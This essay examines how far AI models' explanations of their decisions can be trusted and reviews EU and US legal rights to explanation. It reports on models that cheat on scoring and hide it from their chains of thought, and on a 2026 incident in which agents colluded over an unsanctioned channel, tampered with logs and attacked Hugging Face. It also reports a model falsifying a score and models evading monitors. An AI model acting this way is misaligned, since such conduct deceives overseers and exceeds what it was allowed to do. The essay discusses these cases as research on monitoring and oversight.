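- **Self-regulation.** Giving a reason makes later decisions more likely to fit it. To test this, record the stated reason, present new cases in which it points the other way, and see whether the decisions follow.
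- **A shared makeup.** The explainer works enough like others whom people know well that its hidden faults are likely to be familiar ones. To test this, ask people who know those others to predict its mistakes on new cases.
- **Exposure to questioning and sanction.** Someone can question the explanation and compare it with the record, and a false one has consequences that change what the explainer, or whoever is responsible for it, does next. To test this, find out what happened the last time an explanation turned out to be false.

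## What a language model's account of itself is worth

A bank that replaces its loan model with a language model no longer needs a second program to explain a refusal, because it can ask the model. The reply will be fluent and may sound much like a loan officer's. It could be any of three kinds of account:

- An **explanation after the fact** is text the model writes when someone asks about an answer it has already given.
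- A **chain of thought** is text it writes while working towards the answer.
- An **introspective report** is a statement about its internal state at the time, such as "I am thinking about the applicant's debts".

A model produces all of them one token at a time, so they can look alike. But each relates differently to the model's computation, and the evidence for trusting each one differs too.

### Explaining an answer already given

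In a circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues examined how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other determined the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

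The model described the method that schools teach. Carrying the 1 does give 95, so the description justifies the answer, but it is false as an explanation of what the model did. The model learned to add by getting sums right, and to describe addition from people's written descriptions of it. Training did not require the description to match the method. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they gave a plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings.

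A model that gives one wrong explanation may still have some access to its own reasons. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested for such access by training one model to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the same facts from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, but only on simple tasks.

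*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues, is closer to the human study of rented homes. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as between two flats, using randomly drawn weights that were never stated. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately, though it could not have guessed them from what people usually prefer. Further training in reporting made it more accurate, even about other choices. Like people, models can have some knowledge of how they weigh a list of stated factors.

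A model's explanation constrains its later decisions less than a person's explanation constrains theirs. A recruiter who has told colleagues that experience matters will remember it at the next interview. A model's explanation stays in the text it processes for the rest of the conversation, so its later answers may well be consistent with it. But the next applicant's conversation starts without that text unless the bank's software carries it over.

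### When the text does the work

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use it as memory. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot finish a problem in one pass if the problem needs more successive steps than the layers allow. But it can write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. For example, if Claude writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, later passes can use the carried 1.

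*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. Models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and they have had difficulty leaving information out of it even when told to. Neither reason covers easy problems, which a model can solve without writing anything.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed how misleading a model's explanation of its answer can be in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A), and across 13 sets of tasks this and similar tricks cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Asked without the trick whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside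 the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport, a model reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the trick, it reasoned that the phrase was uncommon in football and that "eighteen" probably referred to some other sport. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

Those models are old, and their makers had not trained them to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had this training. They asked each question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains that left it out were longer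 on average than those that included it, so brevity was not the reason.

The researchers also rewarded models for giving wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to give these answers on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

A model can copy a hint without writing out any reasoning, so these experiments test chains of thought where they are least likely to be faithful. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which separates reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. The distinction is fair, but it does little to reassure someone refused a loan. A model can also act on a prejudice about birthplace in a single pass, then write an explanation that attributes the refusal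 to the applicant's debts.

### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

Developers read chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour, so the text does not have to be complete as long as it reveals enough to detect the misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during programming tasks to check whether it was exploiting flaws in the scoring. This could work far better than reading only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

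A model penalised in training for bad intentions in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty either by dropping the intentions or by no longer writing them down. OpenAI has therefore tried to reward only the results of reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in the reasoning itself. Pachocki adds that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning product, o1-preview, from users mainly for this purpose. Developers soon face pressure to make any text that customers can read polite and presentable.

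Google has measured what happens when a developer does train on the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run not part of any released model. During the run, signs that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring rose by 26%, while words about doing so fell by 61%. The share of exploits that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not train on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning exploits about as often as before. This is fairly strong evidence for OpenAI's rule, although it comes from one small run.

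### What the reasoning told investigators

In July 2026 several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the ExploitGym benchmark. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

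*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. A log of actions can show that an agent altered a file, but investigators can much more easily establish whether the agent was confused, obeying an instruction or trying to fool a scorer if it wrote down its plan. 凤凰网 reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's agents stayed readable even when they tried to alter their own records, and that METR found no evidence that any had managed to tamper with the reasoning.

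The investigators depended on OpenAI for this material. METR (2026) says that OpenAI invited its team back twice after the first visit, the second time to supply a more comprehensive set of transcripts, and OpenAI could redact information that was not public. The reasoning also helped people understand the attack afterwards. Stopping it would have been harder, because someone or something would have had to read the text of a thousand agents as they wrote it.

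Even a faithful chain of thought can contain bad reasons, like those Claude Mythos 5 gave in its own July incident for treating real organisations as simulated. Pachocki thinks that a model trained hard enough on very difficult goals can learn to bend well-meaning thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Investigators who read such a chain learn how the model reached its decision, but they should not assume that its description of the situation is true or even sincere.

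### Less to read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity. Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper, said in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on such reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes.

Models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is less clear which reasoning is unsupervised.

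Models have also become better at controlling what they write while they reason. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a finding titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but by September its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, its newest model, was substantially better at this than its predecessors. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found the same trend in recent models that it had told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this without being told.

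The last cause is that models can do more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model has to answer straight away. It estimates that the problems Astra solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those solved by the best earlier model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, links the trend to improvements in how well models predict text before any later training. Some design changes have the same effect. draganover (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and mentions reports that Astra passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. If so, Astra can take more steps before writing each word, which weakens the main reason for expecting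 it to write those steps down.

OpenAI's system card measures the combined effect. It uses tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in which a second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about what it did. In one kind of test, the researchers change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. The monitor's score is

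(share of real cases it detects) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when the chains were long, but remained in two of the tests. One of these gave the model a health question along with the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning presented what looked like an independent case for them, much as in the experiments with planted hints. Astra's reasoning was therefore less faithful than Sol's about this kind of influence.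 Its final answers, which users see, were more faithful, because they acknowledged the patient's influence more often than Sol's did.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, and the model sometimes succeeded. The company saw no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed for a task as unrelated text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. A well-behaved model that is hard to monitor may be safer today than a worse-behaved one that is easy to monitor, but monitoring provides part of the evidence that a model is well behaved.

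*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the report behind UK AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged a decline in Gemini 4 Argon too, and UK AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. As Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the 2025 paper called on developers to report such changes, and the system card reports them at length.

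### Asking a model what is on its mind

To check an introspective report, researchers need to know what the model's internal state really is. Jack Lindsey arranged this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by planting the state himself:

1. Record the model's activations on text about a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and subtract its activations on other text. The difference is a vector that stands for the concept.
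2. Tell the model that someone may have inserted a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the vector while the model reads and answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an inserted thought, and identifies it, before it has written anything that would give the concept away.

The last condition matters because a model that has started writing about shouting could infer the rest from its own words, as an onlooker would. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the strength and layer that worked best. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to have noticed a thought. So when the model did report a thought, one had been inserted, but it missed most of them.

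In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So the model's answer drew on earlier activations that represented what it was about to write, and altering them could make the answer false. Like the participants who defended a photograph they had rejected, the model gave reasons for a choice it had not made.

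Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) goes further and tries to identify which internal states a model can report. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of only the small part of brain activity that is broadcast across the brain. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes no position on whether models have experiences.

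Its method is the *Jacobian lens*, which translates an activation vector into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Let *h* be the vector at some layer. If someone nudges *h* slightly, the final layer's vectors will shift, both for this token and for later ones. A table of numbers *J*, called a Jacobian, records how large each shift is for each nudge. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand different texts, so that *J* reflects what a vector generally disposes the model to write and not what one text happens to call for. They then computed

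word scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

where "norm" rescales the vector and *W* is the model's own table for turning final-layer vectors into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result was partly guaranteed, because they had built the lens to find whatever affects the model's words, so a further test is more informative. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens can express, which was only 6 or 7% of it, and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the small part moved the new concept into the model's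 five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part.

The researchers also repeated the test with inserted thoughts, and in most trials the model named the inserted concept, such as lightning. However, when they inserted nothing and began the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected something, its most likely answer was "elephant". The experiment is therefore better evidence about which thought a model will name than about whether it can tell that a thought is there.

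What the reports leave out matters as much for trust. Most of what the model does, including grammar and simple recall, runs without the part that it can report on. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part, which the lens can read. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Reasoning in several steps does use the part it can report on. When asked about the legs of "the animal that spins webs", the model uses an unwritten "spider" to reach its answer. When the researchers changed this to "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

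A loan model might therefore be able to report a comparison it worked through in steps, but not a tendency to mark down certain postcodes. People have much the same difficulty reporting influences of this kind, which are the ones a regulator most wants to find.

The lens reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as approximate. An older, simpler method captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably. Still, a readout does not depend on the model's honesty. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a pre-release test, the word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model wrote the figures.

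### Training models to give better accounts

If models explain themselves badly because training never rewarded them for accuracy, developers could try rewarding it, but they would need to know which explanations are accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers, training models to describe, for example, which parts of a prompt had influenced an answer. A model learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it, even when the others were more capable, so it seems to have had some access to its own workings that they lacked.

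Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, need no correct answers. Their method rewards a chain of thought *C* for being informative about the model's own output *Y*, as measured by their *mutual information*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the chain of thought, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because someone had trained the model against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method uses no monitor, so it does not train the model to satisfy one.

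But a chain of thought can predict an output perfectly and still misstate its cause. If a loan model always writes "the debts are too high" before refusing foreign-born applicants, a reader can foresee every refusal without learning that birthplace is the cause. Reading the chain should therefore help more with predicting what a model will do than with finding out why.

Peters argues that giving reasons shapes what people do next, and Anthropic reports a result that bears on this. It trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although the training had not rewarded that behaviour. Removing the related concepts from the model's activations undid most of the improvement. What a model is disposed to say can therefore affect what it does, as in people. However, the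 developers had to change the model's weights to produce this effect, and a model's weights do not change when it gives an applicant a reason.

### Whether good answers under questioning are enough

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, think people should worry less about the inside of the box. Writing for Warwick Business School, they reason roughly as follows:

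1. People cannot inspect one another's brains, and the reasons they give are often invented afterwards.
2. They manage to trust one another anyway, by asking for reasons, challenging them and checking that they stay consistent.
3. People can question an AI system in the same way.
4. So a system that answers challenges coherently and corrects itself can earn practical trust without anyone understanding its internals.

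They add that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable or be deceiving the people who question it. They still consider research on internals important for safety, and they want the questioning to continue for as long as people use the system.

Premise 2 leaves out part of why questioning people works. A witness who lies under cross-examination has to remember the lie, may contradict someone else and can go to prison. A language model can reread what it has written in the conversation, so it can easily stay consistent. Asking many separate copies of the model would not help much either, because copies share their mistakes, and a hundred copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably all say they add by carrying the 1.

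Chater and Myers recommend asking what the system would say if some assumption changed. This works better if the question is answered by testing what the model does. A bank could ask its model, "Would you have approved this person if they had been born here?", but it would get only the model's account of what it would have done. The bank could instead resubmit the application in a new conversation, changing only the birthplace, and see what the model decides. This takes hardly any more effort and does not rely on the model's knowledge of itself.

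Questioning a model may well be enough when users can see whether its advice works. Someone who asks a model to fix a spreadsheet can challenge its reasoning and then check the totals. But an applicant who challenges a rejection has nothing to check the reply against, and may drop the complaint because the reply is persuasive.

### What each kind of account can support

**Explanations after the fact** are useful as suggestions. A bank should test them on the model, as it should test SHAP's numbers, before passing them on to an applicant. If an explanation also includes a justification, people can judge that on its merits, as they would a stranger's argument.

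**Chains of thought** are currently the most useful of the three. A chain that contains a plan to cheat is good evidence of cheating and worth acting on, but an innocent chain is only weak evidence of innocence, and it becomes weaker as models manage harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. Anyone who relies on chains of thought should know whether the developer trained on them, and should have recent measurements for that model, because results from its predecessor may no longer hold.

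A language model's introspective reports are connected to what happens inside it, but they are still too patchy to settle any question about a person's loan, diagnosis or criminal sentence. Researchers can learn from these reports when they can also examine the model's activations, and they should rely on the activations if the two disagree.

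## What is owed to a person judged by an opaque system

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her finances too weak in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good.

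Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which calls her CK. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation, or at least a proper account of why it could not give one. The agency sent her nothing more, and the dispute was still going on more than five years later.

CK might have wanted an explanation for *recourse*, meaning advice on what to change to get a contract next time, or for *contestability*, meaning the ability to challenge the refusal effectively if she thought it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability by the information it requires, which must give the person a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. This information must show a serious enough possibility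 of error to warrant a review, but it doesn't have to prove one. Advice to earn more might have helped CK in a year's time, but giving it would have meant assuming that the agency was right about her.

### Acting for oneself within institutions

Kate Vredenburgh gave an influential moral argument for explanations in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In outline:

1. Banks, employers and public offices make decisions that shape people's lives, under rules those people did not choose.
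2. To look after their own interests, people need to know the rules well enough to plan, and to know enough about a past decision to notice a mistake or an injustice and get it corrected.
3. This ability, which Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, matters a great deal to people, and institutions can usually support it at a reasonable cost.
4. So people have a right to explanations of such decisions.

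One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. Huang and Grote add that he had reports from earlier jobs indicating the disorder did not affect his work. The reports could help him only if he knew the tests had counted against him.

Critics mostly attack premise 3. Some argue that a right to explanation would demand more openness than people expect of service companies, public bodies or even scientists, which is a form of the double-standard argument. Others doubt that the explanations would be useful. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Norbert Paulo argue in a 2025 paper that most people lack the combination of statistical skill and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation. Grote and Paulo favour something like the regulation of medicines, where independent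 institutions establish that a product is safe and patients do not have to understand it. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that the right exists.

The comparison with medicines has a weakness in a case like CK's. Even if a regulator had found the agency's scores accurate for Austrians in general, that would not have helped her if the agency had made a mistake about her in particular. She also could not refuse the score the way a patient can refuse a drug. But the critics have a good case against a *general* right. A streaming service that recommends the wrong film owes nobody an explanation, and a person who receives thousands of automated decisions a year could not read an explanation of each. Vredenburgh's argument is most convincing where a decision does serious harm and the person can do something about it.

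### Giving a person due consideration

Suppose CK could have done nothing about the score and the agency had made no error. An explanation would then have been of little practical use to her, but the companies might still have treated her badly.

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2025), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl locate the wrong in how someone makes the decision instead of in what they say afterwards. They argue that people who decide important matters for others owe them *duties of consideration*, which concern both the evidence and the way the decision-maker acts on it. The argument goes roughly like this:

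1. Anyone who decides about another person's important interests should do so on good evidence and for appropriate reasons.
2. A decision-maker who relies on an opaque system may not know which facts its output depends on, or whether those facts are relevant to the person.
3. So the decision-maker may fail to give the person due consideration, even when the output is accurate.

A lender could reply that using the most accurate score available takes applicants more seriously than trusting a loan officer's hunch. This is a good defence of the score as evidence, provided that its track record covers people like the applicant, but it is less convincing as a defence of the reasons for a particular decision. A score can be an accurate guide to general creditworthiness without settling whether this person should have a €10 phone contract. Someone at the phone company could have asked that question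 without knowing anything about the agency's software.

If Grant, Behrends and Basl are right, a company cannot make up for a careless decision by explaining it well. The explanation is still useful as evidence of whether anyone considered the person properly.

### Reasons why the decision is right

On another view, CK was owed a justification of the refusal, and it did not matter what had happened inside the agency's software. The argument is as follows:

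1. People ask for explanations because they want to know whether a decision was fair, what to do next and whether to challenge it.
2. Whether a decision is right depends on the facts about the person and the standards that apply, not on how a machine arrived at it.
3. An accurate account of the machine may mention only stand-ins for those facts, such as a postcode, and so leave the person no wiser.
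4. So people are owed the reasons that make the decision right.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) defends a version of this view for credit scoring. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank should treat a credit agency's score the same way.

An American case supports premise 3. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a program meant to direct extra medical care to the sickest patients predicted how much patients would cost. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. A perfect description of how it predicted costs would not have settled whether it should have been predicting costs.

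The demand for a justification might also have helped CK sooner than a technical explanation would have. The agency had told her that her credit was very good, so it would have had trouble justifying the refusal.

But a sound justification can conceal discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses applicants born abroad if their debts exceed 30% of their income, and applicants born locally only if their debts exceed 40%. Either limit is reasonable, so a refusal letter that cites the 30% limit contains a good reason. The injustice is that the bank uses two limits. Someone who compared many letters could discover this, but an applicant has only one. To challenge the refusal, the applicant needs to know that a different birthplace would have changed it, which is a fact about how the bank made the decision. Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because one standard for a right decision is that it did not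 depend on something forbidden.

### Explanations that give power to the explainer

Vredenburgh assumes that explanations strengthen the person who receives them. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that they can also strengthen whoever gives them. The argument concerns governments and mainly targets counterfactual explanations.

Some American authorities use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system advising parents on how to keep their child. It might tell them to arrive on time for appointments, but also to move house or start mental health treatment. The advice gives the parents a way to keep the child, but because the stakes leave them no real choice, they have to reorganise their lives on the advice of a system they cannot question. If they comply, they confirm the system's patterns, which makes the system harder to reform.

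Pamuk argues that governments should publicly justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have settled politically. One example is an American policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half. Students could learn what not to post from a list of the phrases that the tool treats as suspicious, but the list would not show that the government was entitled to judge them this way.

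Public justification suits systems that governments impose on whole populations. It would be a poor substitute for an individual explanation in CK's case, because a general debate about credit scoring could not have shown that the agency's account of her contradicted itself.

### The right in EU data protection law

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

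Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation or only to some general information.

Credit scoring posed another difficulty, because an agency calculates the score and a bank uses it. The bank could argue that its decision was not fully automated, since an employee had made it, and the agency could argue that it had only calculated a number. The person might then have no claim against either. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. The German court that referred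 the case had found that a low SCHUFA score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when a lender treats the score as one consideration among several.

CK's case then settled what the explanation has to contain. The administrative court in Vienna had consulted an expert, who recommended that the agency give her the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

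The CJEU required something easier to read:

- The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how.
- The explanation has to be concise and in plain language. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- A company cannot escape the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated.
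- The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and the demand for plain language means that non-specialists must be able to follow it. Rudin argues that it is hard to explain a black box both faithfully and plainly. The ruling does not ban black boxes, though, because a company can run its model on altered applications to find out how different data would change the result. A company may therefore be able to meet this interpretability requirement without understanding its model's weights.

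The judges also addressed the contradiction in CK's file, saying that the agency has to explain any difference between the profile that led to the refusal and the score it sent her.

The Vienna court had worried that a company could send a false explanation without anyone finding out. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, so people have no general right to everything they would need to check an explanation themselves. Instead, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that member states may not decide the matter in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

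This arrangement works well for a scorecard, since an official can compare the formula with the explanation. For a neural network, the official would learn little from reading the weights and would need to run the model. The CJEU did not settle CK's dispute, because it only interprets EU law and leaves the final decision to the national court.

### Newer rights in the EU

The GDPR's right still depends on the decision being automated, or close to it. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, applying whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the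 lender to review the decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

They would probably not have helped CK, who would still have needed the GDPR. The directive's definition of credit generally excludes continuing services that customers pay for in instalments while they receive them, such as an ordinary phone contract.

The EU AI Act's Article 86 covers decisions in other fields too. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on output from one of the high-risk systems the Act lists, which include systems for hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of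 the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so an applicant could use Article 86 even when a recruiter made the final choice with the help of an AI ranking.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers that. But "to the extent" could also be read more narrowly, so that Article 86 still supplies whatever the other law omits, such as an account of the part the system played alongside a human decision-maker.

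The starting date is also a little uncertain. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that description it kept its original date. But the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk were postponed to 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to.

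### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The Austrian agency's answer to CK, that it had weighted her data equally, would hardly have met this requirement.

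The official commentary on Regulation B puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender that refused a car loan because of the car's age has to give that reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, although it does not tell the applicant whether another year at the same address would have been enough. The applicant would learn this from the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, which describes how different data would have changed the result.

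The commentary also leaves lenders some choice in how to identify the principal reasons. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
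|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| Debt | 15 | 20 | 24 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant is 8 points short on income and 5 on debt, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 4 and 9, so debt is the main reason. SHAP's numbers depend on the comparison group in the same way, so applicants who do not know which group the lender used may work on the wrong problem.

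In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, concluded in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves the lender unable to state specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. That is a strict interpretability requirement, stricter than anything the CJEU spelled out. The Bureau can withdraw the circular, but it cannot repeal the duty to give reasons, which rests on an Act of Congress. The circular's conclusion also follows from that duty, since a lender must know its actual reasons to state them.

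### The charge of regulatory fiction

Górski argues that technical explanations produce a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the law but consumers learn nothing they can use. The main evidence is from studies of how people respond to such explanations. For example, lawyers who were shown passages of text with the most influential words marked were unsure how to interpret them. Górski adds that banks use these methods mostly to improve their own models.

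Courts have sometimes accepted explanations that do not address the individual's case. According to Górski, the Amsterdam court of appeal required a company to disclose only the overall weights it gave each factor. A lending model might give income half the weight in general, even though one applicant was refused because of their credit history. The overall weights would be accurate, but they would mislead that applicant about the reason for the refusal.

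The CJEU partly answered this charge in CK's case. It required companies to explain how they used a particular person's data to reach a particular result, and it rejected a bare formula as an explanation. General weights alone are hard to reconcile with that duty. Górski is still right that a company could satisfy the wording with a short, accurate statement that the person cannot act on.

Górski's remedy has a similar risk. The consumer would get a justification setting out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument that connects them. A language model might write it, using the case file and the output of an explanation method. But language models can produce convincing reasons for answers they reached in some other way, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Górski recognises that they make things up and proposes adding logical rules based on expert knowledge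 of common cases. These rules could catch a false statement about the applicant's income, but could not easily catch a true one that had nothing to do with the refusal. A consumer would find such a statement harder to challenge than a table of weights, because it would look like a good reason.

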